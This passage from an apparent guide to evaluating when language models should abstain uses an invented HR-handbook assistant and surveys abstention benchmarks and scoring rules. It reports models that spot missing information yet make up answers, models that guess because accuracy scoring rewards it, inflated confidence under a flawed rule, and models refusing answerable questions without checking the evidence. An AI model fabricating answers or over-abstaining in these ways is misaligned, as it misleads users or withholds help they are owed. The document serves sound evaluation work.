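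### Questions nobody can answer and questions this model can't

A model may also fail an answerable question because it lacks the knowledge or skill. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this "model uncertainty" from "data uncertainty", where the question itself is ambiguous or incomplete. Evaluators can label data uncertainty in advance but not model uncertainty, so Ren and colleagues assign a question to model uncertainty only after the model under test has failed it.

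A question that has an answer may be beyond one model but not another. On difficult factual questions that all had answers, and without web search, Gemini 3 Flash answered 32.3% correctly and GPT-5 mini answered 2.4%.

The company should therefore never label an item unanswerable just because Model A got it wrong. The item keeps its reference answer, and a model that declines to answer it is over-abstaining, even if declining is better than answering wrongly.

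The two situations also call for different next steps: the assistant should ask for anything the employee left out, but if the question is beyond the model's ability, it should search further or pass the question to a person. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models and found that they often confused the two situations. On olympiad mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 84.8 out of 100 for recognising its own limits, while the version with extended reasoning scored 0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to treat every problem as solvable, and so to attribute their failures to flaws in the question.

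With the handbook assistant, the label also depends on the text the model receives. If the search step misses page 14, the model can't answer the carry-over question and is right to abstain. But the assistant as a whole has failed, because the handbook contains the answer. The team should label each item according to the text recorded with it.

### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two nearly identical items whose correct responses differ. To make one, the team deletes a fact from an answerable item and leaves everything else alone. The invented leave rule, under which ordinary unpaid absence doesn't count towards the first 90 days but unpaid parental leave does, gives a good example:

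| Question: am I earning leave yet? | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Today is my 95th day, and I took ten days of unpaid parental leave. | Yes |
| Today is my 95th day, and I took ten days off. | Asks what kind of absence it was |
| Today is my 105th day, and I took ten days off. | Yes |

The two questions about day 95 are a matched pair. Without the kind of absence, either 85 or 95 days could count, and the answer is no for 85 and yes for 95. The question about day 105 looks just as incomplete, but the answer is yes because at least 95 days count whatever the kind of absence. A missing fact makes a question unanswerable only if two realistic values of that fact lead to different answers. The question writer should record both values and both answers so that a reviewer can check them.

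The team can also delete the fact that answers a question from the supplied text. For the question "By when do I have to use the leave I carried over?", they would remove "and must take them by 31 March" from the passage. The question is identical in the original and edited items, so its wording can't reveal which one is unanswerable. Deleting the whole answer works best. If the question had also asked how many days carry over, the model could still have answered that part, and the grading rule would have to cover partial answers.

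Each question should go to the model in a new conversation. Otherwise the model could find the missing fact in the other half of the pair.

A model can get a perfect score on 30 unanswerable items by declining everything. Pairs prevent this if, as with the questions about days 89, 90 and 91, the model earns credit only for getting the whole group right. Declining everything then scores zero, and so does always answering. Suppose a model abstains at random on a share *a* of all questions. Its chance of getting a pair right is at most

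*a* × (1 − *a*),

which is never more than 25%. To do better, the model has to respond to the difference between the two questions.

Even without pairs, comparing abstention rates on the two groups of items helps show whether a model is declining indiscriminately. In the invented results, Model B wasn't, since it abstained on 27 of the 30 unanswerable items (90%) and 15 of the 90 answerable ones (17%). Model A abstained on 20% of the unanswerable items and none of the answerable ones. But the unanswerable items might also have been about harder topics, which could explain the difference in rates, and only pairs rule that out.

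### Is the question really unanswerable?

SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, mixes questions that a passage answers with questions that it doesn't. One of its unanswerable questions is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" If the question is taken literally, any figure except the true one is a correct answer. Most readers would assume the writer meant "What is", which makes the question answerable if the passage gives the figure. A model could also decline the question just because it sounds odd, without reading the passage.

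Another SQuAD 2.0 item, which Kirichenko and colleagues reproduce, is much better. The passage describes events that a university holds every May and every January, and the question is what the university holds every February. An ordinary reader could ask that, and would only discover that there is no answer by reading the passage.

Three checks catch most bad items.

Two experts should try to answer each question using only the text that the model will receive, to check that it really is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a set of web search questions because many turned out to be answerable without the missing passage. In a set based on an employee handbook, general knowledge is the most likely source of such answers. If an employee asks for the legal minimum amount of leave and the handbook doesn't mention it, a model may still answer correctly that it is 5.6 weeks in the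 UK. The company has to decide whether the assistant may use such knowledge and state the rule in the model's instructions.

One colleague's opinion isn't enough to confirm that a question is unanswerable, because people misjudge these questions too. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort questions into answerable and "not definitively answerable". The 83 people whose results they analysed did better than chance but were less accurate on unanswerable mathematics problems than on answerable ones.

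A question that leaves out a detail can still be answerable if people would fill it in the same way. The edge case "Today is my 91st day. Am I earning leave?" is strictly unanswerable because it doesn't say whether the employee has taken unpaid leave, but anyone in HR would assume an ordinary employee with no absences and answer yes. If five colleagues independently make the same assumption and give the same answer, the item belongs with the answerable ones. For a similar reason, Kirichenko and colleagues left out a group of questions that didn't specify a date. Those questions usually had more than one acceptable answer, so declining wasn't clearly right.

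A question's wording can reveal that it is unanswerable. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on SelfAware, a benchmark that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. Given a random question of each kind, a program that looked only at the words, without understanding them, picked out the unanswerable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption, the same method managed only 59%.

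The company can do this check without software. Someone who doesn't know the leave rules reads 30 unanswerable questions mixed with their 30 answerable twins, without the handbook text, and guesses which are which. If the wording gives no clues, they should get about 30 of the 60 right. A score of 45 would mean that the wording of many questions shows which kind they are. The team should then rewrite those questions, or make the answerable versions unanswerable by deleting the fact from the supplied text.

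### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues also wanted unanswerable questions in mathematics and science, where models are strongest. They took problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU that give some background before the final question, and made a copy of each with the background deleted. One copy asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is three metres above the ground, and offers four possible speeds, but doesn't give the ladder's length or any other speed. Another is just "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four options about parts of a cell.

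Deleting everything is quick, but it leaves questions that look broken, so these items should be easier to decline than a carefully made pair. Models often answered them anyway. On the ladder problem, the reasoning model s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, tried out various lengths to match the options, and chose 6√2. (A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out long working before it answers.)

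They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

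The largest Llama model was about fifty times the size of the smallest, but abstained on only two percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. Reasoning training raised accuracy in both pairs of models compared, but lowered abstention by 20 and 28 percentage points. The "24%" often quoted from this study is the average of those two drops, in percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to the 69% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, so the size of the drop may depend on the training method.

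Results also varied widely between datasets. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknowable answers, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted the patient's details. A company that tested only questions about the future could easily and wrongly conclude that its assistant reliably declines questions it can't answer.

### Do newer models decline more often?

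The 2026 studies that reuse *AbstentionBench* questions mostly cover small models that anyone can download. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each with a reasoning and an ordinary version, on questions from *AbstentionBench* and a similar test. Although they warned every model that information might be missing, the reasoning versions still had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when they did more reasoning, and model size made little difference.

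The leading models of early 2026 still made many mistakes on questions with false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions with a mistake built in, such as the assumption that Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer, solves every problem in a much larger class. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of them correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%. Both did better on ordinary open questions about quantum computing, scoring 79.7% and 81.4% respectively.

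BullshitBench tests whether models challenge nonsensical questions written in professional-sounding language. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance, according to Arena's description of the test. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that every model accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Claude models began to challenge it more than 70% of the time. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the grading heavily rewards a flat refusal to engage, so a high score partly reflects a model's style. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help may score lower, although many users would prefer its response.

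By the autumn of 2026, some leading models had the opposite problem and abstained on questions that had answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) had AI agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. On the 12 questions with insufficient evidence, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. The questions that required recognising something in an image all had answers, but GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of its runs on those, usually without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4.2%.

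Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research. Each question had two matched versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

| Model | Abstained with the correct answer present | Abstained with it removed |
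|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across all eight models. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, which seems unfair to Astra because the models had to answer from memory, and a model that can't recall an obscure finding is right to abstain. The published rates imply that when the correct option was there and Astra chose an answer, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, so many of Astra's abstentions were probably on findings it couldn't recall.

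The second column shows Astra's smaller failure. It gave the correct answer in about 34% of its responses when that answer was available, but removing the answer raised its abstentions by only 11 points. In most of the remaining cases it probably chose a wrong option. No expert checked the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible. The handbook set should therefore include the relevant passage with both halves of a pair, so that a model needs only to read carefully to find the gap.

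Answerable questions are just as useful for interpreting a low abstention rate. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model running on the user's device abstained on 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises and on 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones. That model could become much more cautious, whereas GPT-6 Astra needs to become less cautious on the satellite questions.

### Why do reasoning models answer anyway?

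In many failures, the model's reasoning correctly identifies that the question can't be answered, but its final answer doesn't reflect this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models unsolvable mathematics problems, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The weakest model abstained on 17% of them and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 54%. When the models failed, they either made up the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

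Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had gone round in circles, the model could give a correct "I don't know" at some point. It could also often explain why the problem was unsolvable when asked, but that request gives away the conclusion. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier they trained on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, it could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. Wagner's result with SelfAware is a reason for some caution here too, since a classifier can pick up differences in wording.

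Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found the same pattern in the small model Qwen3-4B. One of their problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone, and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before it. Even when the model identified a missing fact in its working, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first quarter of the working was enough to identify what was missing, and that the rest was largely redundant.

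The usual explanation is that developers train reasoning models on problems that all have answers, and reward only correct final answers. Answering "I don't know" never gets a reward, so the models learn to guess. The comparisons between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model support this explanation. A more direct test by Kirichenko and colleagues gives weaker support. They tested the Tülu 3 models after successive stages of training, and the stage that rewards checkable answers lowered average abstention by only one or two points.

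Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, propose that the model is answering a different question from the user's. Their method has the model reconstruct the question from its working alone, and flags the response if the reconstruction doesn't match the original. It beat the best competing method in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their proposal is compatible with the explanation from training, because a model that fills in the payphone's missing rate has in effect changed the question.

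Most of the remedies involve more training:

- Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem alone, and its correct abstentions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement, which suggests that the gap in the question was what mattered.
- Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised working that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7%, and the working became 44% shorter.
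- Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, deal with problems that are solvable but too hard for the model. They gave partial reward for abstaining. On a difficult mathematics competition, the error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

A company that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it but can change its instructions. Li and Gu added two sentences telling Qwen3-4B to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. Correct abstentions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. But when Wagner told small models to check each question for false assumptions, they challenged sound questions as well as faulty ones. The company should test any new instruction on both questions in each matched pair.

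### When an assumption is better than "I don't know"

When an employee asks "How many days' leave do I get?" without giving their hours, the assistant could reply "25 days if you work full time, and proportionately fewer if you work part time" instead of asking for them. (The 25 days are invented.) This reply is probably more useful than a question, because most employees can apply it at once. It is therefore fair to object to any test that gives credit only for declining. Tsvilodub and colleagues agree that models should refuse incomplete requests only when the missing information is critical.

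Researchers are inconsistent in how they treat answers that depend on a stated assumption. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* count a response as an abstention even if it answers an ambiguous question separately for each possible meaning. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar instructions but adds "making assumptions" to the list of ways to abstain. Liu and colleagues, however, told their models not to introduce any assumptions. A model that states an assumption and then answers could therefore pass one test and fail another, so the two abstention rates wouldn't be comparable.

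The company can decide this for each question when it writes the grading rules. If the missing fact has only two or three possible values, a reply that covers them all should count as a correct abstention, since it doesn't commit to one answer. For the employee on day 95 who took ten days off, that would be "Not yet if it was ordinary unpaid leave, otherwise yes." If there are too many possibilities to list, as with "What's the deadline?", the assistant should ask for the missing fact.

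A reply that states one assumption and answers only for that case is harder to judge. It may be good enough when the assistant assumes that a question about the Christmas shutdown means this year's, since a mistake would be easy to notice, but not for a question about the notice period for parental leave, where an employee who overlooks the assumption could face serious consequences. A reply that makes an assumption without stating it should always count as wrong on an unanswerable item, even if the assumption happens to be true for that employee.

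## How should right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" be scored?

Once the grader has marked every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, the company has to decide which model did better. In the invented results, Model A gave 81 correct answers and Model B gave 72. But A also gave 33 wrong answers, 24 of them to questions that have no answer, while B gave six wrong answers in total. Whether A's nine extra correct answers outweigh its 27 extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so the company should look at several rates separately before combining them into one score.

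### Four rates

Two of the rates describe the answers a model gives, and two describe its abstentions:

- coverage is the share of items on which the model gives a definite answer;
- accuracy when answering is the share of those definite answers that are correct;
- abstention recall is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains;
- abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable items.

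| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, answerable items | 90 of 90 (100%) | 75 of 90 (83%) |
| Accuracy when answering, answerable items | 81 of 90 (90%) | 72 of 75 (96%) |
| Accuracy when answering, all 120 items | 81 of 114 (71%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| Abstention recall | 6 of 30 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Abstention precision | 6 of 6 (100%) | 27 of 42 (64%) |

Accuracy when answering means little without coverage, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. Accuracy also depends on whether unanswerable items are counted. Every definite answer to one of these is wrong, so including them lowers A's accuracy from 90% to 71%.

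Abstention precision is the least useful of the four, because it depends heavily on the share of unanswerable items in the set. They make up 25% of the handbook set. If they were only 3% of what staff ask, then out of 1,000 questions B would abstain on 27 of the 30 unanswerable ones and about 162 of the 970 answerable ones. Its precision would be 14% instead of 64%, although its behaviour hadn't changed. The over-abstention rate, which is 15 of 90 answerable items (17%) for B and zero for A, doesn't depend on that share.

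Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate F1, which combines recall and precision into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). B gets 0.75 and A gets 0.33. A model that declined all 120 questions would get 0.40, more than A, which is a good reason not to rely on F1 here. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without cause. Some leading models of late 2026 do, so a team should now give over-abstention equal attention.

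### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose the assistant's search step finds the wrong page, and the model assigns a 20% probability to employees being able to carry over five days. Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so answering "five days" scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the probability were 1%.

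Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in an exam because blank and wrong answers both score zero. They prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a passable response with factual errors.

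A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's hardly changed. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly all the questions it had declined before but got only about one in ten of them right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

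Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that such scores help explain why models still make things up, since developers choose and adjust models to do well on the main benchmarks. That is plausible, but their proof and experiments show only that the incentive exists, not how much of the problem it causes.

### How large should the penalty be?

The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

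*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. Turning the formula round gives the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Answer only if more than this likely to be right | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 |
| 25% | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
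| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the scoring rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so at a threshold of 85% a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. These are the same scores multiplied by 1 − *t*, so they rank models in the same order.

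Over the 120 handbook items, Model A scores 81 − 33*L* and Model B scores 72 − 6*L*, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. A scores higher only if *L* is below 1/3. The company would therefore prefer A on this set only if it wanted an assistant that answers when it is only 25% sure.

The company can work out its own penalty by comparing correct and wrong answers with an abstention. Suppose an employee emails HR after getting "I don't know". If a correct answer would save ten minutes compared with sending that email, and a wrong one would waste an extra thirty, the penalty is 3.

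The company can also use the threshold to check whether B is too cautious. It can repeat the 15 answerable questions that B declined and tell B to make its best guess. If B gets 13 right, it should have answered them under a penalty of 3, because 13 out of 15 is above 75%. If it gets five right, it should have declined, as it did.

### The share of unanswerable questions can decide the winner

The company put 30 unanswerable items in its set so that it could measure abstention properly, not because a quarter of staff questions have no answer. A score over all 120 items therefore gives them far more weight than they have in use. The table compares the average score per question on this set with the score if 3% of real questions were unanswerable (treating the 90 answerable items as typical of the rest):

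| Penalty | A, 25% unanswerable | B, 25% unanswerable | A, 3% unanswerable | B, 3% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.873 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.752 | 0.741 |
| 3 | −0.150 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.670 |
| 9 | −1.800 | 0.150 | −0.216 | 0.458 |

With a penalty of 1, B leads comfortably on the set, but A leads narrowly at 3%. The figures for A at 3% come from

0.97 × (81 − 9)/90 + 0.03 × (−24)/30 = 0.776 − 0.024 = 0.752.

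The two models tie when about 4.5% of questions are unanswerable. Below that, B loses more points by declining questions it could have answered than A loses by inventing answers. It is hard to determine which side of 4.5% the company is on. If someone checked 400 random questions from the log against the handbook and found 12 unanswerable, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

A smaller choice, whether to give points for a correct abstention, can also reverse the result. The scores above give no points for any abstention, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule. But when a contractor asks about leave, "the handbook covers only employees" is the best response, and the company might reasonably give it a full point. With that change, B beats A on the 120 items at every penalty, and it leads by 0.768 to 0.758 even when 3% of questions are unanswerable and the penalty is 1. Gaps of 0.01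 are far too small to mean anything in a set this size, so at a penalty of 1 the company should treat the models as tied. At a penalty of 3, B is clearly ahead under either rule and with either mix of questions.

### Who decides how bad a wrong answer is?

A penalty is a judgement about harm, and people can object that an evaluator should not hide such a judgement in a score. Kalai and colleagues accept that the real value of a response is subjective and depends on the context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

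Using plain accuracy is also a judgement, because its penalty of zero gives a wrong deadline the same score as "please ask HR". Hardly anyone at the company would accept that. Wrong answers hurt employees, while abstentions send extra emails to HR, so if HR alone chose the penalty, it might choose one that suited itself.

People can choose between two models without agreeing on an exact penalty for wrong answers. When 3% of questions are unanswerable, A and B tie at a penalty of about 1.1. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does clearly more harm than a correct one does good should choose B, whether they would set the penalty at 2 or 20. The company can publish this tie point and let readers apply their own view.

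A single penalty also counts all mistakes equally. The company can set a higher penalty for items where a mistake would be most serious, such as the notice deadline for parental leave, as long as it sets the penalties before seeing which items each model got wrong.

### AA-Omniscience, and how one number misleads

The best-known public test that penalises wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and dropped those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models had to answer from memory, without web search, and the instructions told them that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the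 responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*), which gives three measures:

- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*);
- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*);
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts, whereas in programming an attempt that may not work can still be useful. This is a value judgement, so the score suits only tasks where that judgement holds.

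Of 36 models in November 2025, only three scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but of the questions they didn't get right, they answered 64% and 81% wrongly, respectively. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined everything would still score 0.

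Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Version 1.1 came out in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. One model's old score therefore can't be fairly compared with another's new one, but a rise from 4.8 to 67 on a harder set of questions is clearly real progress.

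If 79% of the leader's responses were correct and its net score is 67, about 12% were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so even the best model on this test usually guesses when it doesn't know, instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

The order by hallucination rate is quite different. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is very few by current standards. A model that size can't store many specialist facts and probably declines most of the questions. If, for example, it got 5% of the questions right, an 8% hallucination rate on the other 95% would mean wrong answers to 7.6% of all questions, so most of the answers it gave would be wrong.

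The hallucination rate can also make a model look worse than it is. On the 90 answerable handbook items, Model A never abstains, so all nine of its failures are wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 100%. The rate would still be 100% if Model A had made only one mistake.

Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into a general index of model ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the index leaves out the net score and counts accuracy for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%, a third of the credit available for this test, although its net score would be zero.

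### Confidence ratings and the risk-coverage curve

B's results show one balance between answering and declining, but the company may prefer another. If a model gives a confidence rating with each answer, the company can choose the balance itself by having the software withhold every answer below a cut-off. Suppose Model A rated its answers like this (the ratings are invented):

| Show answers rated at least | Shown, of 90 answerable | Wrong among them | Error rate | Shown, of 30 unanswerable |
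|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 9 | 10.0% | 24 |
| 80% | 84 | 6 | 7.1% | 21 |
| 90% | 75 | 2 | 2.7% | 14 |
| 95% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 9 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. If the ratings contained no information, the error rate would stay near 10% at every cut-off. With perfect ratings, the nine wrong answers would be removed first, and the error rate would reach zero with 81 answers left.

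The curve allows a fairer comparison between the models. B answered 75 of the answerable questions and got three wrong. With a cut-off of 90%, A also answers 75 and gets two wrong, so B's only advantage on these questions was that it declined more often. The company might still choose B, because A confidently answers 14 unanswerable questions at that cut-off, compared with three for B (last column).

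Real ratings are often less helpful than these. Moon found that 12 versions of small models that anyone can download gave nearly all their answers ratings close to the maximum. Moon got a better signal by asking each model in a new conversation whether its own answer was correct, reading off the probability it gave to "yes", and using questions with known answers to convert that into a realistic chance of being right. Without any cut-off, the models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With a cut-off of 50%, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With a cut-off of 75%, they answered 17% and got 82% of those right, and with a cut-off of 90%, they answered 4% and got 89% of those right.

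That conversion needs more data than a small evaluation set can supply. For one model, a 75% cut-off did worse than declining every question when Moon set it with 100 labelled questions, and slightly better with 200. The data also has to come from questions similar to those the model will be scored on. When Moon tuned the method on trivia questions and applied it to a set that included obscure facts, the 75% cut-off again did worse than declining every question. A company that picks the best cut-off from its 120 items and reports the score on the same 120 will overstate how well the cut-off works.

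Teams sometimes score a model's confidence ratings too, and a badly designed rule can encourage false confidence. *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in images, gives a correct answer points equal to its stated confidence, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.25. Because a wrong answer scores 0 whatever the stated confidence, a model that answers does best by always claiming 100%. With a 70% chance of being right, it scores 0.70 on average by claiming 100% but only 0.49 by stating 70%.

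The Brier score avoids this. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it always states 100%, so overstating its confidence worsens its score.

A model needs good answers as well as accurate confidence ratings. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have perfectly accurate ratings if it stated 0% confidence each time.

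### Should the model know the scoring rule?

A student who knows that wrong answers lose marks will guess less. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to give models the same information by putting the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026, and also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score without and then with the safeguard:

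| | Plain accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers plain accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the rule. Stating the rule also raises all four models' scores, even without the safeguard. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

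Small models seem to respond to the wording of the instructions, not to the stated threshold. Moon stated a threshold of 75% and found that the 12 models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the penalty in the instructions and also asked for a confidence rating, and Moon reports that abstention again barely changed as the penalty rose. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is taking the risk into account. A team can check by running the same items at two stated thresholds and seeing whether the model abstains more often at the higher one.

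Other evaluators deliberately don't tell the model the rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial assistants that answer from documents, as the handbook assistant does, and applied a penalty of 4 without telling them, to measure how the products behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that withholding the rule is closer to real use, since people rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

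The choice is easier for a company testing its own assistant. Employees won't state a scoring rule when they ask a question, but the company writes the assistant's standing instructions. If adding "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" improves the results, the company should use that sentence in the product as well as the test.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts, with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for typical questions, edge cases and unanswerable items separately. Anyone can calculate every rate in this section from it, using whatever penalty they prefer. A short report for the handbook assistant would add:

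- coverage and accuracy when answering, always side by side and for answerable items only;
- the abstention rate on unanswerable items and on answerable ones;
- the average score at a penalty that the company chose before the test, and at one lower and one higher penalty;
- the share of unanswerable questions behind each average score, and whether a correct abstention earned a point;
- the penalty at which the two models tie;
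- what the instructions told the models about abstaining.

If managers insist on a single figure, the company should report the average score at its chosen penalty, weighted to match real traffic, alongside the score for declining every question, which is zero if abstentions earn nothing. With a penalty of 3, Model A averages −0.15 on the 120 items, so by the company's estimate of harm, staff who asked this mix of questions would be better off emailing HR.

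## Can a program or another model do the grading?

A program or a second language model can grade the responses, but each tends to err in one direction, so the company needs a hand-graded sample to know how far to trust the total. With only 120 responses from each model, a person may as well grade them all. Automatic grading becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of responses.

### What each grader gets wrong

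Take the question about carrying over leave, whose reference answer is "Five days, by 31 March".

| Grader | How it decides | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Accepts only the same characters as the reference | Rejects "5 days, by 31 March" |
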